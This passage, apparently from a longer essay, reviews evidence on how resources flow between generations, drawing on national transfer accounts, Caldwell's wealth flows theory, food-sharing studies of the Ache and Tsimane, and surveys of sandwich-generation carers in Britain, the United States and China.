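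The split between women and men is sharper in Italy. Women do more unpaid work than they benefit from at every age from 20, while men benefit from more unpaid work than they do throughout their lives. In the market accounts, men produce nearly all of the surplus in middle life, €200 billion against €4 billion for women. Including unpaid work lowers men's surplus to €164 billion and raises women's to €93 billion.

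In Austria, men provide 71% of the money and bought goods that change hands within households, and women provide 74% of the unpaid work. Women provide 51% of the two combined. Of the €93 billion total, €50 billion goes to people under 25 and most of the rest passes between partners, so not everything adults give at home counts as giving to the young.

### Inheritance and lifetime gifts

None of these estimates includes inheritance, because the data on transfers of wealth are too poor to include in the accounts. In the Austrian figures, people under 25 consumed about €460 a year more than their recorded income and transfers could pay for. Austrians don't usually borrow for everyday spending, so the money probably came from relatives in other households, or from gifts and inheritances that the accounts don't cover.

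Inheritance is neither labour income nor consumption, so counting it would leave Germany's arrow pointing upward. It would change the balance of transfers alone, which ran upward by 0.5 years of prime-age labour income in Hungary and by 0.2 in Austria.

Surprisingly little inheritance would reverse the balance in Hungary and Austria. Suppose that wealth passes on average from people of 82 to people of 52, or 30 years down the age scale. To cancel Hungary's upward balance, the yearly flow per inhabitant would have to equal 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 1.7% of a prime-age worker's yearly labour income. Austria would need about 0.7%. If one inhabitant in a hundred dies each year, the average Hungarian would have to leave 1.7 years' worth of that income to the next generation, and the average Austrian 0.7 years' worth. Gifts during life would lower the amount needed, and whatever goes to a surviving husband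 or wife doesn't count.

Many older people own a home worth more than that, so a full count would probably not show a net flow from young to old in these two countries. But leaving a bequest doesn't mean that someone put their children first. A man who saves for a nursing home and dies before he needs one leaves his daughter the money whether or not he meant to.

### Why states give more to the old

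The most familiar explanation is that older people vote in large numbers and politicians court them. Gál and colleagues describe a literature on "grey power" that starts from trends in public spending. Old people receive more than old people did in the past, and more than children do, by a rising ratio. We would expect this if older voters were getting their way. But the evidence covers only spending, and young voters who expect to grow old might choose the same policies.

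That second possibility treats the pension as insurance for one's own old age. Vanhuysse, Medgyesi and Gal (2021), in *Welfare states as lifecycle redistribution machines*, start from the fact that people can't store the meals and nursing they will need in retirement, so a worker has to give up some of what she produces now in return for a claim on what younger people will produce later. A state pension gives her a weak claim of this kind, because a later government can change how the pension is calculated.

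A study of over 400,000 people in 22 European Union countries in 2010 compared the effects of age and social status on what people received from the state. Age accounted for 25% of the variation in benefits and status for 1%. In every status group, people over 63 received more than they paid. These systems look a lot like insurance, because they collect from nearly everyone in middle life and pay nearly everyone in old age.

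Benefits for 10-to-18-year-olds hardly varied with status, but among the oldest people, the highest-status tenth received 70% more than the lowest tenth. You would expect the opposite if the aim were to help needy old people. Larger pensions for people who earned and paid in more would produce this pattern, but so might influential pensioners protecting their own interests.

The remaining explanation is that states spend less on children because parents pay for them anyway. Babies also need an adult to spend money for them, while pensioners can manage their own. Gál and colleagues note that private child-rearing returned even in communes that tried to abolish it, and *Taxing reproduction* mentions the same reversal in the Israeli kibbutzim. Children in state institutions also tend to do worse than others, though early fostering or adoption can often limit the harm. It is therefore plausible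 that the state cannot easily take over from parents.

It doesn't explain why states give so much to the old. Nor does it mean that states have no part in raising children, since public education came before state support for the old. According to Vanhuysse and colleagues, taxes on working-age people are much higher in Sweden than in Taiwan, but the combined burden of net public and private transfers is nearly the same. Swedes support their parents' generation through the state, while Taiwanese workers support their own parents directly. Part of the apparent bias of European states towards the old may therefore be support that families once gave directly and now give through taxes.

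Insurance and parental responsibility together can explain most of the pattern even if older voters have no special power, but they don't rule out such power. Measuring its effect would require cases where the electorate aged and spending changed while people's expectations for their own retirement stayed the same.

### Pensions and priority

Suppose a 40-year-old woman pays €400 a month into a state pension scheme. The accounts record this as an upward transfer, from younger to older people. She has to pay, so we can't tell from the payment whom she would help first. Her vote might be better evidence, but if she votes to keep the scheme, she may be thinking of her mother, her own retirement, or the bills she would have to pay if her mother had no pension. Avoiding those bills could even be a way of protecting what she spends on her son.

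Her priorities would be clearer if she could cut current pensions to pay for schools, with her own future pension guaranteed and her mother's needs covered. Refusing would then suggest that she puts older people first, but ordinary pension contributions don't offer her that choice.

Another difficulty is that the accounts classify state and private pensions differently. If the woman saved the same €400 in a private fund, her spending in retirement would count as coming from her own assets, whereas under the state scheme it counts as a transfer from younger people. Vanhuysse and colleagues point out that in both cases she would be living on what younger people produce at the time. A country that replaced state pensions with private funds could eventually report a smaller upward transfer even if people cared about the old as much as before.

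## Food sharing among foragers and small farmers

In a village without pensions, wages or banks, small children and old people who can no longer find their own food depend on others to feed them. Anthropologists have measured who feeds whom in a handful of societies where people produce most of their own food. Their records show what families do when the state plays little part, and are relevant to an old argument about why people in poor countries had so many children.

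### Wealth flows theory

In the 1960s and 1970s the demographer John Caldwell studied farming villages in West Africa. Many experts then thought that poor families would have fewer children once someone explained and supplied contraception. In *Demographic Transition Theory*, Caldwell and colleagues (2006) recount that nobody in the more remote parts of Ghana and Nigeria understood him when he suggested that the largest families might be the worst off. Children there needed little besides food. They carried messages, collected firewood and herded animals, and later supported their parents.

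In 1976 John Caldwell proposed what became known as wealth flows theory. He argued that children in high-fertility societies make their parents richer, so having as many as possible is rational, and that fertility falls when wealth starts to flow from parents to children, who then cost more than they bring in.

Caldwell meant "wealth" broadly. Schoen quotes a definition that covers guarantees as well as money, goods and services. A son who has never given his father a meal can still count as a source of wealth, because the father can rely on him in a famine. He treated this security like an insurance policy on which the son was paying the premiums.

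Evolutionary theorists predicted the opposite, that parents always give their children more than they get back, because natural selection favours behaviour that helps descendants survive and reproduce. One way to compare the two predictions is to measure how much food parents and children give each other in a society where women have many children.

### Three groups in Paraguay and Peru

Kaplan (1994), in *Evolutionary and wealth flows theories of fertility*, tested both theories on three groups studied in the 1980s: the Ache of Paraguay, who hunted and gathered, and the Piro and Machiguenga of Peru, who also kept gardens. On Ache foraging trips, two or three researchers travelled with the band and weighed, counted or measured nearly everything it acquired. They converted the amounts to calories using standard food tables. The Ache shared food throughout the band and ate most of it within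 a day, so the researchers had hardly any stored food to track.

Researchers can measure the life-cycle deficit in calories instead of money by comparing what people produce at each age with what they eat. Kaplan found that children in three groups produced no more than 25% of their calories before age 18, and that grandparents kept working to feed their grandchildren. Women in all three groups averaged more than eight births, so on Caldwell's theory food should have flowed from children to parents.

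*Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories* (Lee and Boe, 2024) averages data from Kaplan's three groups with data from the !Kung, foragers in Botswana. At around 20, people in the combined data start to produce as much as they eat. Their output peaks at around 50, and at 65, the last age observed, they still produce substantially more than they eat. Raising a surviving child to 20 takes about ten years' worth of an average person's consumption, after subtracting what the child produces.

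Even in societies that live by physical work, 60-year-olds out-produce 20-year-olds. Gurven and Kaplan's model in *Determinants of Time Allocation across the Lifespan* assumes that returns depend on both strength and skill, and predicts that older adults will move to tasks that need a lot of skill and little strength. Lee and Boe warn that calorie counts can overstate what older people contribute after such a move. Someone who gives up hunting for gathering may bring home as many calories as before, but these societies regard calories from fruit and vegetables as less nourishing than calories from meat.

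The combined curve uses data from just four groups, and researchers studied them at an unusual time. Almost half of the northern Ache died of newly introduced diseases in the eight years after contact with the outside world, starting in 1970. Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan (2014), in *Social and Economic Underpinnings of Human Biodemography*, stress that present-day foragers are not "frozen relics of the past". They mostly live in remote places that others were less interested in developing, and states have suppressed much of the violence between groups.

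Most of the data also compare people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they age. This would mislead if younger people are healthier than their grandparents were but have learned less about hunting. Still, production follows a similar curve among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Hiwi of Venezuela, and groups with such different histories are unlikely to share the pattern by chance.

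### The Tsimane of Bolivia

The old produce a surplus, but we also need to know who eats it. In *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015) traced food from person to person among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in the Bolivian Amazon and get about 95% of their food from their own labour. The study followed 1,254 people in 8 communities for an average of 14 months.

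Interviewers visited each family about twice a week and asked what every member had produced over the previous two days. For each product, they asked who had eaten some at a meal and who had received some raw as a gift. The team credited gifts by weight and divided the rest among the people at the meal according to their likely needs. If a father caught a fish and his daughter ate a fifth of it, the team counted a fifth of its calories as a transfer from him to her. The method relies on memory and assumes that people at a meal eat in proportion to their needs, so it would miss a grandmother giving her share to a child.

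| Net flow of food | Average, calories a day | Change with the giver's age |
|---|---|---|
| Father to all his children | 1,107 | Peaks at 1,737 in his 30s, still clearly downward in his 60s |
| Mother to all her children | 177 | Peaks at 1,042 in her 30s, reverses by her 70s |
| Grandfather to all his grandchildren | 223 | Peaks at 337 in his 60s |
| Grandmother to all her grandchildren | 117 | Peaks at 176 in her 40s |
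| Husband to wife | 273 | Smaller in late middle age |

Sons received more food from their parents than they gave them until about age 15, and daughters did until their late 20s. Grandparents gave each grandchild under 12 about 164 calories a day even when both parents lived in the community. They gave 90 more if the mother was absent and 60 more if the father was.

Some food did go from younger to older relatives among the Tsimane. Sons in their early 20s gave their parents 278 calories a day more than they received. Mothers in their late 60s and 70s received 474 calories a day from their grown children and gave about 50 a day to their grandchildren. Mothers-in-law, particularly those over 60, also received more from their children's spouses than they gave them. These flows are smaller than those from parents to young children, but families do feed old women who can't feed themselves.

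The low average for mothers is misleading because the study counts food only when someone produces it, which leaves out breast milk, cooking and child care. Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan estimate that a Tsimane woman produces about 2,900 calories a day, and 900 fewer for each child she has under three. If we take those 900 calories as a rough measure of what she gives up to look after a toddler, that is nearly as much as the most food she gives all her children at any age.

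Hooper and colleagues also asked whether giving changes with circumstances. They compared 3,279 pairs of families, each with an older and a younger family from the same community, and defined a family's need as what it eats minus what it produces. On average, older families gave a net of about 150 calories a day to the family of a grown child, 113 to the family of a younger sibling, and about 49 to an unrelated younger family. These averages all have wide margins of error.

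How much parents gave to a grown child's family depended more on the parents' own need than on the younger family's. When the parents' need was one standard deviation higher, they gave 0.64 standard deviations less. When the younger family's need was one standard deviation higher, the parents gave only 0.13 standard deviations more, which could be due to chance. With a second measure of need, they gave 0.96 less and 0.42 more, respectively, so the younger family's need probably mattered too.

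In a minority of closely related pairs, the older family had more dependents to feed than the younger one. The statistical model predicts that food then flows from the younger family to the older. Much of the downward flow among the Tsimane therefore occurs because young couples have small children and haven't reached their most productive years. This flow is weak evidence that the Tsimane would feed a hungry child before an equally hungry parent. But need doesn't explain all of it, because older families still gave more to closely related younger families than they received from them when the researchers held need constant.

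The balance between families may be different among the Ache, where young families seem to produce a surplus while those with parents in their 40s and 50s run a deficit. A study on an Ache reservation found that households favoured relatives who had given them more in the past over relatives who would have benefited more, so some of the sharing between relatives there may be exchange rather than generosity.

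In *Does market integration buffer risk, erode traditional sharing practices and increase inequality?*, Gurven, Jaeggi and colleagues examined the Tsimane's growing involvement in markets. The results varied with the type of involvement and with whether the team compared households or villages.

### Caldwell's reply

Caldwell (2005) answered his critics in *On net intergenerational wealth flows*, which the 2006 book reprints. He conceded that just before fertility began to fall, children's farm work may not quite have covered what they consumed. He also admitted that his original theory had wrongly grouped some farmers with hunter-gatherers, and he now thought the two needed separate treatment.

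Children in Kaplan's groups produced little, he argued, because nobody there worked very hard. People worked 3 to 4 hours a day at age 15, 6.5 hours at 40 and 4 hours at 65. Farmers worked much longer. In 1978 he and his colleagues had observers follow everyone in a part of rural Bangladesh for 17 hours a day for a week. Boys aged 5 to 14 worked 5 hours a day and girls 4.7, while men worked 9.4 hours and women 10.9.

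His review of farming studies gives these ages at which children produce as much as they consume, and at which they have made up for everything they consumed earlier.

| Farming population | Covers current consumption | Has made up for past consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ghana, children not at school | 10 | Not given |
| Central and southern Ghana, children not at school | 14–15 | Not given |
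| A village in Bangladesh, boys | 12 | 15 |
| Rural Côte d'Ivoire | 15–19 | 35–39 |
| A Maya village, sons | 17 | 30 |
| A Maya village, daughters | 15 | 31 |

The Bangladeshi figures support Caldwell's theory most strongly, but Mead Cain, who produced them, later disowned them. Cain thought he had overlooked how little work girls did, and that he should have discounted children's work because it came years after the spending on them. Caldwell found the original study more convincing than the retraction, partly because his own observers had seen girls working nearly as long as boys. The figures for Côte d'Ivoire, by contrast, understate children's work, because the survey left out cooking, cleaning and gathering firewood.

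Maya sons left home at 22, when they had made up for only 82% of what they had consumed, and daughters at 19, when they had made up for 76%. Unless the children kept helping after they left, which Caldwell thought possible, their parents never got the rest back. Lee and Boe add that children produced about 60% of the family's output between the 20th and 35th years of the average Maya marriage. A father could reasonably feel then that his children were supporting the household. But much of what the older children produced must have fed their younger brothers and sisters, which is also a downward transfer.

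Caldwell most firmly defended the theory's claim that children serve as insurance. Most people had no bank and no land they could freely sell, so children were the only practical way to carry wealth from youth into old age. In the South Indian villages he studied, all the older women thought they owed much or all of their standard of living to having surviving children, but they were less sure that children brought a net gain over a lifetime. The only really destitute women were those without surviving sons.

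Insurance of this kind would have to be very valuable to reverse the flow among foragers. At ten years of consumption per child, a couple who raise four children give away forty years' worth of food. To get it back as food, both parents would have to live entirely on what their children provide for twenty years, but people in the measured groups still produce a surplus at 65. A meal in a famine is worth far more than a meal in a good year, so the security could still make parents better off for having children, even though most of the food went to the young.

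Caldwell's appeal to short working hours can explain why 15-year-olds in Kaplan's results don't feed themselves, but not why people of 60 work 5 hours a day and give away part of what they produce. He suggested that work fills the time and that hunting lets even old men show their prowess, which may be true. He acknowledged that the evolutionary account fits the evidence, but argued that we don't need it. In his view, sexual appetite alone could have ensured large families, and a strong inborn drive to raise descendants is hard to reconcile with the many people today who are content without children.

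He thought the most convincing sign that children were of net value to their parents was that premodern societies never developed good ways to limit births. That inference is weak, because parents who wanted children for their own sake would also have had little reason to limit births. The groups Kaplan studied had very high fertility even though food flowed from old to young, so a downward flow evidently isn't enough to lower fertility. The theory now has to apply mainly to farmers, whose children come closer to producing as much food as they eat and could be a net gain to their parents once their value as insurance is counted.

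### Elders who control land and marriage

Old farmers can have power over the young that old hunters lack. Caldwell and colleagues describe South Indian households around 1980 in which the oldest man held the land and directed the work of his sons, even married ones, until the family divided the farm. Sons deferred to him partly because he decided who would inherit. Daughters needed the family to find them husbands and raise their dowries. Daughters-in-law did most of the housework and put up with it knowing they would one day be mothers-in-law themselves. The elders rarely needed force, because religion and village opinion made obedience a moral duty.

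The old man who directed the harvest didn't necessarily eat most of it, so his control doesn't show that wealth in these families flowed upward. The family stored the grain and lived on it for the following year. Researchers weighed who ate what among the Ache, but nobody did so for these families. A son who worked for his father until he was 35 expected to own the land he worked. If we count the inheritance, he may have received more than he gave.

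West Africa is a better case for an upward flow because the land usually belonged to the clan, so a father had no farm to leave. He controlled marriage, because in the old subsistence economy only older men had enough livestock and produce to pay bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Men often couldn't use their own share of the land until they married, at nearly 40 a century ago and at about 30 more recently. Until then they worked for their fathers, and by the time that duty ended, their parents were old and needed help.

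The system weakened when young men could earn wages and pay the bridewealth themselves, which suggests that fathers' control had kept some of that labour at home. Control can't have been the only reason, because rural children kept giving their elders a good deal of money, goods and work. In any case, neither labour that a father can command nor a compulsory pension contribution shows whom the giver would put first.

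### Frail elders

Ethnographers have also described foraging bands that left behind or killed old people who were too weak to travel. These accounts should be taken seriously, but many are recollections or second-hand reports, and they seldom include the number of frail people the same band looked after. If a band remembers leaving three old people behind in twenty years, that could be nearly all of its frail members or a small fraction. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from such reports, either for one band or for foragers in general.

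If a group did often abandon its frail elders, the food records would overstate how productive its old people were, because the researchers could interview only the survivors, who would tend to be those able to feed themselves. Abandonment could also partly explain why Kaplan's groups had so few old people, although Caldwell blamed recent epidemics and, to a lesser extent, high birth rates and misreported ages.

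The evidence is better for help given to people who can't work. Hooper, Gurven and Kaplan report that the Tsimane give food and assistance to orphans, to widows, and to sick people until they recover. But feeding a hunter with a broken leg is partly an investment, because he will hunt again. That reason doesn't apply to feeding a dying woman, so generosity to the sick doesn't settle how a band treats the very old.

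People in extreme need have sometimes sacrificed the young as well. Caldwell and colleagues report that families in China, Japan and some Indian castes practised infanticide in crises such as famine, although they consider the evidence for it among prehistoric foragers weak. A band that leaves an old man behind may be putting its children first, or it may be leaving anyone it can't carry. To tell which, we would need to know whether it also left helpless children behind on the same march.

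## Surveys of adults who have both ageing parents and children

Researchers could watch who fed whom in a foraging band, but in a large modern country they have to ask people whom they help. Much of this survey research concerns the sandwich generation, adults who have both an ageing parent and dependent children. Estimates of its size differ greatly, mostly because researchers disagree about whether the definition requires caring for the parent.

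### How many people are in the middle

Horowitz (2026), in *More than half of Americans in their 40s are sandwiched*, reports that 25% of American adults are in the sandwich generation, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 people in September 2025. (One line of the article dates the survey to September 2026, which is after the article was published.) Pew counts people who have a living parent aged 65 or over and either a child under 18 or an adult child they gave money to in the past year. This includes 54% of people in their 40s, 45% of those in their 50s and 25% of those in their 30s.

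Pew counts adults as sandwiched whether or not they care for their parent. If a healthy 70-year-old collects her grandchildren from school every day, her 45-year-old daughter still counts, although the mother is helping the daughter. Among people in their 50s, the sandwiched share rose from 36% in 2021, and Horowitz attributes part of the rise to more of them having a living parent aged 65 or over. Among sandwiched people in their 30s, 90% have only children under 18, while 61% of those in their 50s have no child under 18 but have given money to an adult child.

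Far fewer people look after both a parent and a child. University of Michigan's *"Sandwich generation" study shows challenges of caring* estimates that at least 2.5 million Americans care for a parent over 65 and a child under 18. That is about 1% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 Million Family Caregivers* (2025), from AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives a figure of about 16 million, or 6% of adults. Its definition is looser and covers anyone raising a child under 18 while caring for any adult "loved one", who could be a husband or a friend.

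British estimates vary for the same reasons. The Office for National Statistics counted 1.4 million sandwich carers aged 16 to 64 between 2021 and 2023, about 3% of that age group. It included anyone with a dependent child at home who cared for a sick, disabled or elderly adult relative, including a spouse. Its interviewers also encouraged people to report help they might not think of as care, such as sitting with someone or checking on them. *Sandwich care in the UK* finds that 2% of adults gave sandwich care between 2009 and 2020.

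| Country and period | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Has a parent aged 65 or over, and a child under 18 or an adult child they gave money to | 25% of adults |
| United States, 2025 | Cares for any adult and is raising a child under 18 | About 16 million |
| United States, earlier survey | Cares for a parent over 65 and a child under 18 | At least 2.5 million |
| United Kingdom, 2021–23 | Aged 16 to 64, has a dependent child at home and cares for any adult relative | 1.4 million |

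IMPACT's *Carents Evidence Review* (2025), from a British centre for adult social care, extends the term to people caring for an ageing parent and a grandchild, and mentions "club sandwich" carers, who look after three generations at once. Hodgdon, Wong and Pittman (2021), in *A Scoping Review of the Examination of Sandwiched Caregivers' Psychological Well-being*, reviewed 15 American studies and found it unclear who counted as the older person and who as the younger.

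The choice of definition can reverse comparisons between groups. In the Pew survey, Black adults were slightly less likely than White adults to be in the sandwich generation, at 21% against 23%. *Physical and Mental Health Status Among Sandwich and Nonsandwich Caregivers by Race/Ethnicity* (Miyawaki and Bouldin, 2023) covered only carers aged 45 to 64. Among them, 14.5% of Black carers and 10.2% of White carers lived with a child and cared for a sick or disabled parent or grandparent. Both results can be true because the Pew figures are shares of all adults and the later figures are shares of carers, but the Pew figures can't show who provides care.

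Surveys taken at a single time also miss many people who are sandwich carers at other times. In *Do mental and physical health trajectories change around transitions into sandwich care?*, Xue, Lacey and colleagues used ten yearly rounds of a British survey, from 2009 to 2020. They identified 4,552 parents of children under 16 who began caring for an older relative at some point, and 17,964 who never cared for any adult. About one in five parents in that comparison was therefore a sandwich carer at some time, while only about 2% of the population is one at any given moment.

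The figure at any one moment is low mostly because of timing. Among British women in the 1990s, the share caring for a parent or parent-in-law peaked at 19% between the ages of 50 and 54, when only 13% still had a child under 18 at home. Only 2% were in both groups. Supporting a parent and a grown child at the same time is more common. *Sandwiched between Aging Parents and Boomerang Kids* (Wiemers and Bianchi, 2014) studied American women in late middle age. In the later published version, as summarised in the Population Reference Bureau's *Family Caregiving* (2016), one woman in ten aged 45 to 64 gave substantial care to a parent and also gave money or a home to a child of 25 or over.

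### Who gets more money and time

The most lopsided figures come from the United States in the 1980s. Gale and Scholz (1993), in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Accumulation of Wealth*, used a national survey that asked household heads in 1986 whether they had given $3,000 or more in support to other households, or received that much from them, over the previous three years. Givers reported that 74.9% of the money went to their children and 7.7% to their parents, a ratio of almost ten to one. Receivers reported that 83.6% came from their parents and 3.1% from their children, a ratio of 27 to one.

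These are shares of two different totals, $126 billion reported by givers and only $65 billion reported by receivers. Parents said they had given their children about $94 billion, while children said they had received about $54 billion. Children said they had given their parents nearly $10 billion, while parents said they had received $2 billion. Receivers reported less than givers in both directions, and the gap was proportionally much larger for giving to parents.

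The $3,000 threshold explains some of the first gap. If a couple gives $2,500 to each of two daughters, the couple reports $5,000 and the daughters report nothing. The threshold can't explain the second gap so easily, because a mother who gets money from several children would be more likely to pass it than any one of them. Older parents may be embarrassed to say their children support them, but the gap could also be due to chance. Only 166 households in the survey had received a large gift, and 3.6% of those had received one from their children. That is about six households, if the weighting doesn't distort the figure much, so I wouldn't rely on the difference between 27 to one and, say, 15 to one.

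The threshold also leaves out small, regular help. A son who sends his mother $80 a month gives her $2,880 in three years, and the survey counts none of it. The average large gift to a parent was about half the size of the average large gift to a child, so a larger share of gifts to parents probably fell below the threshold. But the figures also exclude the $97 billion that parents spent on college and everything they spent on children still living at home.

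Many of the givers had nobody older to give to. Their average age was 55, and most people who help a child buy a house at 70 have outlived their parents. The ten-to-one ratio therefore shows where large gifts went nationally, but it is weak evidence about people who could have given to either parents or children.

*Between elderly parents and adult children* (Grundy and Henretta, 2006) compared the help given by women aged 55 to 69 who had both a child and a living parent or parent-in-law, using a British survey from 1988 and an American one from 1998. Among married American women, 66% helped a child and 50% helped a parent. Among married British women, the figures were 65% and 55%. More women helped a child than a parent in both countries, but the ratio was far below ten to one. These figures count women who gave any substantial help, in money or time, so a woman who paid for her son's wedding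 and drove her father to the doctor every week would count once in each group.

Results are less uniform across countries. In the scoping review by Wong and colleagues, four studies found that adults helped their children more often than their parents, and five found the reverse. (The review gives its coverage as 25 countries in one place and 30 in another.) In Europe, parents in the south were more likely than those in the north to receive care from their children, although southern families had fewer helping relationships overall. In the north, help seems to reach more relatives in smaller amounts, and grandparents were more likely to look after grandchildren.

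Need explains much of who receives help. In the same review, older people received more from their children if they were in poor health and less if they had higher incomes. Adult children received more if they were unemployed, disabled or still studying. So even if everyone has the same priorities, a survey will show help going from parents to children if it samples healthy pensioners with struggling children, and from children to parents if it samples poor, widowed pensioners with salaried children.

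### Families in East Asia

The results on support from children to parents matter most in East Asia, where adult children have long had a strong duty to support their parents. Wong and colleagues report that Asian parents received financial support more often than parents elsewhere, and North American parents least often. Older Asians were also less likely than older North Americans to support the young. According to *Overage labor, intergenerational financial support, and depression among older rural residents*, most old people in rural China once relied almost entirely on their children for money, under a tradition of raising children as security for old age.

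Duty explains part of this, since people with a stronger sense of obligation gave their parents more. Another part is that the parents had no other income. Old people who received social security assistance got less money from their children. In the national accounts, Taiwanese families cover about a third of what their old people lack and still spend more on the young.

Interviews are more informative about what happens when both generations need the same person. *Caring alone*, a study of China's one-child generation, follows people who have no brothers or sisters to share the work. One man, who was watching his son grow up, had concluded that he could not be both a good husband and father and a devoted son. Another had spent a year and a half at his sick father's side almost day and night, partly because his father wanted him there rather than a paid carer. He seems to have put his father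 first during that time, but we don't know whether he had a small child at home or how many people in his position would have done the same.

*Stress and coping among dual caregivers in China* describes how childcare competes with care for ageing parents. Small children need constant watching, while an older person may need little help until an illness or a fall, and then need someone at the bedside all day. Some carers found looking after the child more exhausting, and others found looking after a bedridden parent harder. A 35-year-old woman took her eight-month-old baby to her mother-in-law's home each morning, where the two women took turns to eat and hold the baby. A survey might count this woman as supporting both generations, even though her mother-in-law was helping her with the baby.

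The Asian evidence shows adults giving more help to their parents than adults in North America do, and it includes individual cases where a parent was put ahead of a child. But it doesn't establish that parents there generally take precedence over children who need help just as much.

### Does helping a child mean less help for a parent?

Researchers have two rival expectations about middle-aged women with both children and living parents. One is that women who help a child are less likely to help a parent, because any money or time they give the child can't go to the parent. The other is that these women are more likely to help a parent, because some families are close and help in every direction, while others hardly help at all.

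Grundy and Henretta tested this with the women described above. The odds ratios in the last column of the table are adjusted for age, income, occupation, disability and the number and ages of the woman's children. An odds ratio above 1 means that women who help a child are more likely to help a parent too.

| Women aged 55 to 69 | Helped a parent, among those who helped a child | Helped a parent, among those who did not | Adjusted odds ratio |
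|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, married (276) | 61% | 51% | 2.13 |
| Britain, unmarried (72) | 55% | 61% | 0.82 |
| United States, married (1,654) | 55% | 40% | 1.76 |
| United States, unmarried (565) | 48% | 37% | 1.79 |

In three of the four groups, women who helped a child were more likely to help a parent. The exception was a group of 72 women, where the difference could easily be due to chance. About a third of all the women helped both generations, and about a fifth helped neither.

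Grundy and Henretta say that married women in Britain are "twice as likely" to help a parent if they help a child, which overstates the result. The doubling is in the odds, which are the number who help divided by the number who don't. Doubling the odds from a starting point of 51% gives about 68%, and the unadjusted difference is only ten percentage points.

The surveys also found signs that children and parents compete for help. Among married British women, those with three or more children had about half the odds of helping a parent as those with one child. Compared with mothers of one, they were also about three times as likely to help only their children rather than both generations. In the United States, married women with a child still at home were somewhat less likely to help a parent, although those with a child under 25 were more likely to do so. Wong and colleagues found several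 studies in which people with children of their own gave their parents less money, practical help or emotional support.

These results are more consistent than they seem. Having three children, or a child at home, increases the demands on a woman, and women with more demands on them tend to do less for their parents. But helping a child is a choice, and it also reflects a woman's character and her family. When we compare women by how much they help their children, we are partly comparing generous people with less generous ones.

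That can hide competition completely. Suppose 100 women have close families and 100 have distant ones, and that in both groups helping a child takes time away from a parent.

| Invented families | Women who help a child | Of these, help a parent | Women who don't help a child | Of these, help a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Distant | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
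| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

In both close and distant families, women who help a child are 15 percentage points less likely to help a parent than women who don't. When the two kinds of family are combined, women who help a child are 24 points more likely to help a parent. A researcher who couldn't tell close families from distant ones would conclude that women who help a child tend to help a parent too.

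Scholz, Seshadri and Sicinski (2014), in *Long-Run Determinants of Intergenerational Transfers*, provide independent evidence that families differ in this way. They found that people who had received a gift from their own parents were much more likely to give to their own children, even after allowing for income and wealth. But need, rather than generosity, can also produce this pattern. Poor health and unemployment run in families, so a woman whose son needs money is more likely to have a mother who needs it too. Grundy and Henretta acknowledge that they had no measure of either generation's needs.

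Selection can also exaggerate how much children and ageing parents compete for an adult's help. Suppose a widow has two daughters, one with three small children and one with none, and the family agrees that the childless daughter will look after her. A survey would show that the daughter with children does less for her mother, even though the mother gets all the care she needs and nobody has put the children ahead of her.

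Partners, and especially spouses, may also take up time that adults would otherwise give their parents. Patterson (2022), in *Cohabiting adult children's transfers to parents in the United States*, found that adults living with an unmarried partner gave their parents less time than people who had never married did, but more than married people did. However, never-married people are also more likely to live with their parents, which may partly explain why they give them more time.

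The University of Michigan team's results seem to count against the idea that children and ageing parents compete for carers' time. Carers with a child under 18 gave their older parents about 75 hours of care in the previous month, and so did carers without one. The parents of carers with a child under 18 also received more hours of care in total, because they were more likely to have several helpers. But the comparison leaves out anyone whose children kept them from caring for a parent at all.

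A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could avoid much of this. Ideally, it would include a woman who already helps her mother when her son loses his job, while her mother's health and her own income stay the same. If she then spends fewer hours helping her mother, her son's need has displaced her mother's. Differences between generous and ungenerous families couldn't explain the drop, because she is in the same family throughout. Grundy and Henretta asked for research on how much each generation receives and how those amounts change over time. The strongest panel studies of sandwich carers track the carer's own health instead of these amounts.

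### What carers give up

If a woman cares for her mother without doing less for her children, the time has to come from her work, her leisure or her sleep. Comparing carers with other people exaggerates these losses if people with worse jobs or worse health are more likely to become carers. To avoid this, Xue and colleagues followed British parents from before they became carers to as long as eight years afterwards. They matched each one with a parent of the same sex, age and education, and a similar income and family, who never became a carer. The sandwich carers were 37 on average, and two thirds were women.

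Psychological distress rose by 0.5 points more in parents who took up care than in the comparison parents (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). The scale runs from 0 to 36, so the average effect is small. Distress stayed higher for several years. A separate mental functioning score, from 0 to 100, fell by 0.5 points, and physical health did not change on average.

About one carer in eight spent 20 hours a week or more on older relatives. Compared with people who cared for less than five hours, their distress rose by a further 0.8 points, their mental functioning fell by a further 1.4 and their physical functioning fell by a further 0.9. This comparison comes from the note under the results table, but the article's text describes some of the same figures as differences from parents who weren't carers. The distress questionnaire includes worries about sleep, but the study reports only the total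 score, so we can't tell from it how much sleep carers lose.

Caring did not cause all of this. The people who gave the most care were already becoming more distressed a year before they said they had started. They may have been helping for some time without calling it care, as Xue and colleagues suggest, or they may have been watching a parent get ill. Someone whose mother has dementia would be distressed even if a nurse did all the work. To isolate the effect of caring, we would have to compare carers with people whose parents were just as ill but who left the care to others.

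Taking up care had about the same effect on men as on women in this study, but women do much more of the intensive care. About 15% of the mothers cared for 20 hours a week or more, against 4% of the fathers, and mothers made up 87% of everyone who did. Xue and colleagues, however, cite a European study in which caring for both generations after 50 harmed women's psychological health but not men's. *Mental Health Trajectories of Men and Women Who Start Providing Personal Care* covers carers in general, using data on 68,075 Europeans aged 50 and over. Depressive symptoms rose in both sexes when people began giving regular personal care at home, slightly more among women and people with less wealth.

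Most of the evidence on work and money comes from single surveys. In the ONS figures, 76% of British sandwich carers had jobs, the same share as among all adults. Among those caring for 20 hours a week or more, 49% had jobs, compared with 86% of those caring for less. Of the sandwich carers who looked after someone in their own household, 31% said they couldn't work at all because of it, and another 22% said they couldn't work as much as they wanted.

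| British sandwich carers, 2021–23 | All adults | All sandwich carers | Caring 20 hours a week or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it difficult to manage financially | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Ran out of food in the past year for lack of money | 5% | 8% | 17% |
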